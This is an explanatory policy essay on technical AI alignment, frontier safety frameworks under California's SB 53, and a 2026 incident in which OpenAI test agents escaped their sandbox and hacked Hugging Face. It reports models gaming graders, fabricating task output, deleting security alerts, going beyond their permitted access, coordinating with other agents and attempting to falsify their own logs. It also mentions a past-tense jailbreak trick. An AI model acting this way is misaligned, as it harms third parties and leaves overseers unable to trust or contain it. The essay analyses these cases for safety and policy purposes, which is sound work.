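# What non-experts can ask for to advance technical AI alignment

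## What technical alignment is and how outsiders can affect it

Technical alignment is the research and engineering meant to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what its developers and users intend. It aims to prevent misalignment, in which a model pursues an objective in ways that violate human intent or established limits, even if no harm results. Alignment is separate from capability, so a model that writes excellent software is still misaligned if it tampers with the user's tests to make its code pass.

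Most alignment work concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models, which a small number of companies train. Several US laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training. People outside the field cannot do alignment research on such models, but they can ask a company, government or funder to do something specific, such as running a test before release, letting an auditor in or paying for research. Only some of these actions would change what alignment researchers can find out, and identifying them takes some knowledge of how developers make these models and where the process goes wrong.

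### How developers train a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, made up of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and a large model has billions or trillions of weights. Developers set these weights by training the model in two main stages, rather than writing its behaviour by hand.

In pre-training, developers feed the network enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and have it predict the next word. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes training runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The network learns grammar, facts and much else, but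 at this stage it only continues text and is not yet an assistant.

In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, the attempt gets a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from people's judgements of the answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Automatic checks suit mathematics and coding, and they are central to training reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer.

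### Why rewarding results can produce cheating

A score is a stand-in for what the developer wants, and training strengthens whatever earns the score. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on answers made models better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. The evaluators could reward only what looked right to them, so the training produced answers that looked right. Deception can begin this way even when nobody has asked the model to be persuasive.

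A model can also learn the wrong goal even when it is scored correctly. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because going there had earned the same score in training as getting the coin.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its user plainly did not want. In one, the model had a list of tasks to complete, but the file for one task was empty, and the grading program checked only that every task had an answer in roughly the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, found the empty file, read the grading program and made up a summary of an article that did not exist.

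They then compared four pairs of openly available models, each pair with one model from before reinforcement training for reasoning and one from after. The later model cheated more in every pair, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. An increase in that range would take a model that cheated in 20 runs out of 100 to somewhere between 26 and 54. The rise was far steeper in the coding settings (301% on average) than in the others (43%), as one would expect if models learn the habit on coding tasks. The later models' greater competence probably explains some of the increase, since the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough into the harder tasks to cheat. Explicitly telling a model not to exploit the flaw cut the rate substantially but did not eliminate the cheating.

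Models can understand what users want and still act against it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, describes systems that exploited bugs in scoring code. When asked, these systems disavowed cheating and showed that they knew users did not want it.

### What alignment researchers do about it

Some researchers change the training, either by fixing a scoring rule when someone finds a way to cheat it or by varying the tasks so that the coin is not always in the same corner. These fixes remove the cheats that people have noticed.

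Others test behaviour. An alignment evaluation puts a model in a situation and checks whether it acts as intended, whereas a capability evaluation checks what it is able to do. Testers can cover only the situations they think of. For example, researchers have got past safeguards just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

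Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain or predict its behaviour. In principle, it could expose a model that behaves well only when someone is watching. But a network spreads each piece of information across many units. Bengio and colleagues also warn that current techniques rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them badly.

Reading the chain of thought is easier because it is ordinary text, which a person or another program can search for signs of a plan to cheat. But the text may not reflect what the model is doing. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that models mentioned exploitable features of a task more often after reinforcement training, but could not tell whether those models reasoned about the features more or only wrote down reasoning that earlier models had left out. There is also experimental evidence that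 models can learn to disguise plans to cheat.

Engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to show that a system meets a numerical reliability threshold. Nobody can yet show that a frontier model meets such a threshold for a given harmful behaviour. Bengio and colleagues call alignment in general an open scientific problem.

### Who can act, and what each can compel or pay for

Developers have most of what outsiders might ask for. They know what went into the training data, which safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests. They also run models more capable than any the public can use. They don't need anyone's permission to publish what they know, give outsiders access or delay a release, or to stop doing these things.

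State legislatures can put legal duties on companies that do business in the state and fine those that ignore them. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts over 1,200 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and almost 150 enacted. These totals include bills on deepfakes and biased decision software as well as rogue AI, so they don't measure attention to alignment. The paper advises lawmakers to name precisely the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. For misalignment, that actor is nearly always the developer.

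Congress can do the same for the whole country, spend federal money, and override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would set state AI laws aside for three years; a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A constituent who asks for "federal AI regulation" could get either of these very different proposals.

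The European Union's AI Act already sets binding rules. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training passes 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and report serious incidents. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body, has the staff to test models itself. In 2025 it published results on how well two leading models could do tasks relevant to copying themselves onto new computers. Public and charitable research funders can pay for researchers and for the computing power that researchers outside the companies often lack, though they can't compel anyone to act.

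### Is alignment short of knowledge or of will?

A serious objection to public demands is that alignment is held back by a lack of knowledge, which petitions and laws cannot supply. Computer scientists already want models that do as they are told, and so do their employers, because an obedient product is worth more than a deceptive one. When somebody finds a cheap method that works, companies will adopt it without a campaign. On this view, public pressure may still matter for other AI problems, where companies profit from a risk that everyone else bears.

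The premise about knowledge is sound. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) reviewed the EU, US and Chinese rules of the time and found that many presupposed tools nobody had built. For example, the EU's AI Act calls for evaluation with state-of-the-art protocols, but no evaluation existed for many kinds of risk. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) does not think the field is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI systems speeding up the research.

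But knowledge has inputs, and outsiders have some control over four of them: information, access, money and time.

What a model trains on strongly shapes how it behaves, and filtering the data has been shown to keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model. Researchers cannot study this effect in the models people actually use without knowing what was in the training data. They also need access to the models themselves. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, so an outside group could examine systems it would otherwise have had to guess about.

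Money matters because the cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, which puts independent replication beyond any university. Time matters at each stage of development because safety research takes a while even if AI systems do most of it, as Carlsmith points out in *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety*. He works at Anthropic but writes for himself. The company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. Lifland's pessimism is another reason to want more time. If the answer is many years off, time is the scarcest input, and governments are better placed to supply it than companies that fear losing ground to each other.

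The objection also assumes that a company will act on what it learns. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they "are willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". A company may be unwilling because it could lose customers to a competitor if it delays a release for more testing, and better interpretability tools will not remove that risk.

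The objection is valid against demands that assume a finished science, but not against all demands. The four inputs support attempts at discovery, but they don't guarantee a result.

### Four questions for judging a demand

The argument so far suggests what to ask of any proposal:

1. Does it name an act that someone can observe?
2. Does it give researchers something they lack?
3. Can an outsider check compliance?
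4. Does a bad result change what the developer does?

Asking developers to "make AI safe" fails on every count. It doesn't name a specific action, so no one can check whether it was done. It gives researchers no new data, models, funding or time. It doesn't call for any result that could turn out badly, and every developer can sincerely say they are working on it.

Non-experts could, for example, ask an AI company to give an outside evaluator four weeks, twice a year, with its most capable internal model and the model's raw chains of thought, and to let the evaluator publish without the company's approval. This request is specific and would provide access that researchers lack. It is also realistic, since METR did something similar in early 2026, and the companies involved had no right to approve the public report.

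Checking compliance is harder. In that pilot, any company could withdraw without announcing it, up until it approved the release of its information. Companies could also redact non-public material, and the evaluators flagged a redaction only when they judged the material highly relevant to their conclusions. A better demand would also require companies to announce a withdrawal and the report to mark every redaction.

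The demand as it stands fails on the last question. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), though not to make them highly robust. That finding is worrying, but access alone doesn't require anyone to act on it. The demand needs a further clause, for example that the company will not widen the agents' permissions until it has fixed the weakness and the evaluator has checked the fix.

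Many real demands fall between these two. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement asks nothing of the developers themselves, and a large research budget or, arguably, a speech would satisfy its request to the government.

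A public signal of concern can still be useful. Congressional staff have little time for each proposal, and politicians prefer to back ideas that look likely to win, so visible concern from many insiders helps determine which bills get read carefully. A signal can also change what rivals expect of each other. Carlsmith illustrates this with invented numbers for two countries racing to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your side gets there first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing lowers the risk if you expect the rival to rush, but raises it from 10% to 50% if you expect restraint. Each side's best move therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, and a credible public commitment to go slowly can change that expectation. Such a commitment will have little effect on a rival who thinks the danger is imaginary.

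## Published safety frameworks: California's SB 53 and its first disputed case

The demand lawmakers have enacted most often is that developers publish safety rules and follow them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have a version of it. Developers set out these rules in a safety framework, a document that states how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Several companies were already publishing frameworks when Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Since 1 January 2026, a company that breaks its own rules has risked a fine as well as embarrassment.

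OpenAI withheld its support until Newsom had signed the bill, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Anthropic endorsed the bill and, in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), praised the law for leaving developers flexibility in how they carry out their safety measures. That flexibility has caused most of the trouble with the law so far.

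### What SB 53 requires

The law covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than the usual threshold of 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its main duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue (including affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. The statute, available in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics for the framework, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the mitigations that follow, the use of outside assessors and the risks from models used inside the company. The developer has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the statute sets no thresholds and prescribes no mitigations. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier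 Governance Framework* to meet this law and others, and the section on outside experts opens with "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts". That sentence does not commit OpenAI to consulting anyone, and the statute does not appear to rule out such wording.

When a covered developer releases a new or substantially changed model, it must publish a report with basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. System cards, the long safety documents that companies already publish with new models, count as reports. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

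A company doesn't have to publish a release report for a model it uses only internally, but a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it picks. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The office will start publishing an annual report in 2027, but the law requires that report to cover only safety incidents. Alignment researchers outside the companies therefore receive no information from the summaries.

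Only the Attorney General can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A company can face a penalty for a missing document, a misleading claim about its compliance, an unreported incident or a breach of its own framework.

The law addresses alignment only indirectly. None of the ten topics mentions it by name, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, and the topic on internal use includes models that circumvent oversight. To meet the definition, a single incident must also be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A company can comply without reporting how often its models cheat on tasks or mislead their users, even though these smaller failures are the ones researchers can count and study before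 anything catastrophic happens.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, is more specific than SB 53. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined and must show compliance another way. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) compares the Code with SB 53. Signatories must assess loss of control as a separate risk, and their security measures must guard against a model copying itself out of the company. They must also bring in independent evaluators for a new frontier model, unless it counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days before release. Signatories have had to follow the Code since August 2025, and Kodama and Chen say the European Commission's enforcement starts in August 2026. The public sees less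 than the regulator does. OpenAI, for example, publishes only a summary of its EU framework.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company had released the week before (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 2026). Nobody had yet tested the new law, and the case depended on one line in a table.

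The table is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex is the first model OpenAI decided to treat as High in cybersecurity. For that level, the table lists protections against malicious users. It also lists protections against the model itself, because a model that is good at breaking into computer systems might be able to get around its developer's sandbox and monitoring. This second requirement, which applies to large-scale internal deployment, is worded "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment".

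The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the apparent violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The group repeated the allegation months later in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, under the heading "Evading the rules".

OpenAI had defended itself in a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model. The company wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to take a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, so the safeguards were not required. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it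 had complied with SB 53.

The framework gives this reading some support. The cybersecurity entry includes the phrase "in conjunction with" in the column describing the risk, but the column listing the required safeguards has no such condition. Another table requires a misalignment safeguards report for any model that combines long-range autonomy with High capability in a tracked area. This rule would add little for cybersecurity if High capability alone already triggered the requirement. An outside reader was also unsure well before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, said that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards.

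The plain reading is still the better one, because the framework already lets OpenAI make its argument in a Safeguards Report. OpenAI compiles this report when safeguards are due, setting out the routes to harm, the evidence that each protection works, and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, then reviews it. One of the claims the framework suggests for the report is that the model cannot act autonomously. On the plain reading, OpenAI would have had to argue and defend GPT-5.3-Codex's lack of autonomy in a report, whereas on OpenAI's reading, believing that the model lacked autonomy meant it did not need to write one.

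OpenAI also could not test this belief well, conceding in the system card that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. Some of the other results in the card point towards autonomy. In simulated attacks on computer networks, the model sustained coherent multi-step operations, which OpenAI said suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one of these attacks, it found a stray key in a log and used it to delete the security alerts it had set off. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it still making new findings after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security firm Irregular used to test planning and recovery from errors.

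OpenAI handled these two uncertainties in opposite ways. It took the precaution for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model reached High, even though it had no definitive evidence that it did. It also had no robust test that could rule out long-range autonomy, but in that case it treated the lack of evidence as a reason to go ahead.

To check for misalignment, OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months. The monitoring checked the model's behaviour after the fact and could not stop an action in progress. OpenAI wrote that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, but took the results as a sign that the model had a low propensity for misalignment. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found low but non-zero rates of covert deception. The model's mean score for sabotaging AI research when told to was 0.88 out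 of 1, up from 0.66 for the previous Codex model. Apollo cautioned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest on a model's inability to do harm, and OpenAI's case for skipping the safeguards was such an argument. Apollo's tasks were short and took place in a sandbox, so they don't show whether the model could have sabotaged real work unnoticed.

Outsiders could make this comparison only because OpenAI had published both its rule and an unusually frank account of where it stood. SB 53 deserves limited credit for that, since the company had been publishing system cards long before the law. The law added the possibility of a penalty, but the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI in September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates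 OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), but it concerned a later incident, in which OpenAI models broke into another company's systems.

If the state ever brings a case like this one, good faith may not help OpenAI much. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no similar exception for a company that fails to comply with its own framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the framework meant.

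It would also have to decide which document counts under SB 53. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding under California law. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework, which it names as its framework under SB 53. In July, Nolan called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). The Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers of cyber capability, and the upper two closely follow the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels. But it does not attach particular safeguards to any tier, and it omits the line that the Midas Project relied on. That line is still in the Preparedness Framework, but breaking it may no longer breach the framework that California enforces. A false public statement about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk would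 still be illegal.

### When the author rewrites the rule

Anthropic also kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy when it published its SB 53 framework in December 2025, according to the website TensorFeed. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

A serious argument for such a change is that if one developer stops while others continue with weaker protections, the world could become less safe, because the least careful companies would then set the pace, much as in Carlsmith's example of two racing countries. But the competition in February 2026 was predictable. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and outsiders who had counted on this one found that the company could withdraw it on its own.

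SB 53 would not have prevented the change even if the promise had been in Anthropic's legal framework. A company that materially modifies its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the law sets no minimum standard for the rules.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already included an exit of this kind. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It is easier to hold a company to an exit with conditions than to an unconditional promise that it later withdraws, although here too OpenAI judges whether the conditions are met.

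### Wording that would make a framework checkable

A legislator who wants frameworks to help with alignment could start by requiring minimum content. The alignment material in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework consists mostly of three tiers for loss of control. A model reaches the second tier when, among other things, it can reliably evade detection, including by people or programs reading its chain of thought. OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory", apart from the parts on AI self-improvement, and the document does not name an alignment test that would place a model in one. A stronger law would make each developer list the alignment evaluations it runs, state whether they cover models that only staff can use, and commit to a specific response when a model fails. METR has drafted a sample framework that does some of this, with specific risk scenarios and an explicit account of where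 each mitigation falls short. A November 2025 version also provides for risk reports on internal use.

A more detailed framework would not be enough if the company could still set it aside. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) reaches the conclusion in its title by analysing which actions the framework requires and which it only allows. One reason is that, under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. A law could at least require the company to publicly disclose whenever its leaders overrule their safety reviewers.

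Thresholds need wording that an outsider can apply. OpenAI promises to halt development of a model at the Critical cyber level. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" well-defended systems. After OpenAI's models broke into another company in July 2026, several safety experts thought the models had reached it. Johnston agreed, but told Nolan that the phrase about severity left room for dispute, since the flaws the models used might not have been the most serious kind. Specifying the number of systems and naming a severity scale would have narrowed the dispute. Where no good test exists for a capability, as with long-range autonomy, the framework could require the company to act as though the model has it unless the company can rule it out. OpenAI already followed that rule for cybersecurity. Applied to autonomy, the rule would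 have required the missing report on either reading of the table.

Companies should have to publish changes to their safety frameworks before the changes take effect. Under SB 53, a company can rewrite a rule, release a model under the new version the next day and publish its justification three weeks later. If companies had to publish changes 30 days ahead, with the old rule applying until then, critics would have time to object before the new rule applied. Clarifications should count as changes too. OpenAI explained what its framework had meant in the same document that announced the model. If the stricter reading had applied until 30 days after OpenAI published an amendment, the company could have either written the report or waited a month.

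In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. An expert cited by Fortune (2026) thought the request might also protect OpenAI's lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. Even if so, the change would fill a gap, because release reports come too late for a model that is dangerous during testing.

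Companies can reasonably object to most of this because the science is young, and a test written into a binding document may be obsolete within months. Fining a company for breaking its own promises also gives it a reason to promise less. OpenAI's second, vaguer framework fits that pattern, although it also had to satisfy European law. This is a reason for the statute to set minimum content, which a company cannot drop. The worry about obsolete tests is harder to answer. Legislators could leave the choice of tests to the developer, as SB 53 does, and require only that it name the tests in advance, publish the results and state what a failure will lead to.

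## Incident reports: the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

SB 53 also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state. These reports could show researchers what models did that nobody had planned for, whereas safety frameworks describe what companies plan to do. The first serious case for this requirement came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A California official concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the breach.

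### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to break in and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents ran on either GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use in a version with more safeguards, or an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access.

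Starting on 8 July, agents escaped this environment by exploiting software flaws and using credentials they had found, stolen or forged. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators, reports 17,600 hacking actions.

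Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to agents that were attacking the company's own systems. The staff also traced an account on another company's service, where agents had stored files between 9 and 13 July, and found Hugging Face credentials among the files. On 20 July OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended.

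OpenAI then gave access to METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that there had been warnings for weeks. In late May an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and some agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security alert led responders to similar activity in an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed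 its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

### Did the law require a report?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and they define the term identically. Only California's law was in force in July, since the other two take effect at the start of 2027. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours.

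Most of the definition requires actual harm. Those parts cover injury or death resulting from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights. They also cover harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the financial loss was limited, so none of these parts applies.

The remaining clause covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or ...", provided that this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) of LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, tested the breach against each element in July, when little about it was public.

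On deception, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything. An agent that uses every available means to finish a task is not obviously deceiving anyone. This element looks different after August. METR found that agents had extensively researched how to alter the records of their own activity, because they believed a grader would read those records and disqualify them for cheating. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it small in scale. OpenAI also found such attempts, and says the models were "highly explicit" about them in their chains of thought.

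OpenAI could argue in its defence that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, and that it found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers. But the clause depends on the purpose of the deception, so a failed attempt should count, and its wording doesn't require the target to be a person. Developers use automated graders to find out what their models can do. If the agents had fooled the grader, OpenAI would have had wrong figures for their hacking ability, and it uses those figures to choose safeguards. A court might still decide that a grader is neither a control nor a form of monitoring, but the August evidence makes this element much easier to argue.

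The exception for evaluations protects researchers who provoke deception to study it. ExploitGym measures hacking, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have designed the test to produce falsified records or an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably falls outside the exception.

They consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy, because the break-in caused no injuries and little financial damage, far less harm than mass casualties. But the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. Both happened here, though on a far smaller scale than the definition requires. OpenAI itself writes that the abilities on display "represent a critical shift in the security landscape". Still, the law does not set a baseline for measuring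 the increase in risk, and a developer could reply that the agents only revealed an ability they already had.

The state reached its view before most of this evidence was public. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. METR's report came out 16 days later. The California Assembly's briefing paper for the same hearing listed only incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and left out the deception clause, which was the only one that could have applied.

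Under this definition, whether a break-in is reportable can depend on whether the agents also tried to hide what they were doing. A developer usually learns this by reading transcripts afterwards. Arnold and Llerena object that the duty to report should not depend on already having information that a report is supposed to produce.

The European Union's rules would also have struggled with the breach. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Theft of private code might count as serious harm to property, but that is a stretch. The Code of Practice is more helpful, because it sets a deadline of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. (The deadlines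 for other incidents run from two days, for critical infrastructure, to 15.)

The larger difficulty is that a developer could argue most of the breach fell outside the EU AI Act. The Act excludes models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market, and the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but Redwood Research attributes only about 5% of the activity to it.

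### What alignment researchers would want to know

Even if OpenAI had filed a report in California, researchers would have learned very little from it. SB 53 requires a report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders would have to wait for an annual summary that combines incidents and removes names.

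To prevent a repeat, researchers need to know why the agents did it. Much of the reason is the test itself. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The agents were also more likely to join in the longer they were allowed to work. Researchers could try, for example, removing the impossible tasks or rewarding a model for reporting that a task cannot be done.

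Training conditions matter as well. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that it had been rewarding similar behaviour. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original obtained the original, copied it and received a positive score. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that led up to the incident. Unauthorised probing of OpenAI's infrastructure also became more common in at least one of those runs, and serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply.

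Records of a model's reasoning can completely change the explanation of an incident. OpenAI describes agents that were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR reviewed about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the grader worked. They already had a way to produce correct answers, but thought the grader would check how they had got them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. OpenAI's explanation suggests that developers should guard the answers better. If METR is right, that will not fix the problem, which is what training teaches a model about being graded. The transcripts also show agents recognising that the attack was outside their assigned task and joining it anyway.

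It would also help to know how much the behaviour depends on the setting. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but less so about research models that run without those instructions and software.

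None of the three state laws requires a developer to disclose any of this. The EU's Code comes closer, since a report under it should include a root-cause analysis and any related data on near misses. But that duty applies only when an event counts as a serious incident.

### Investigating the cause

A harmful action does not by itself show that a model is misaligned. The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that when researchers have investigated alarming behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations, such as the model misreading an instruction. Somebody has to rule out such explanations before drawing conclusions about a model's goals.

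On 28 July METR set out how independent researchers could do this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would log incidents systematically and have outsiders lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would first establish what the agents did, whether they tried to deceive people, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

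To do this, investigators would need to go beyond the logs and run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. The most informative experiment would be to retrain a model without some of the data and see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

The August investigation was much smaller. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and the agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did and how they reasoned, but only OpenAI's account of how training led to it. This gap matters because OpenAI's report calls the breach an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events, yet also shows related behaviour increasing during training. If that increase is the more important finding,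 we should expect similar incidents wherever developers train models in the same way. An outside team with access to the training records could test this.

In a later article that Common Dreams covered, Arnold and Llerena argue that no government agency has both the mandate to order such an investigation and the expertise to carry it out. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with specialists such as METR.

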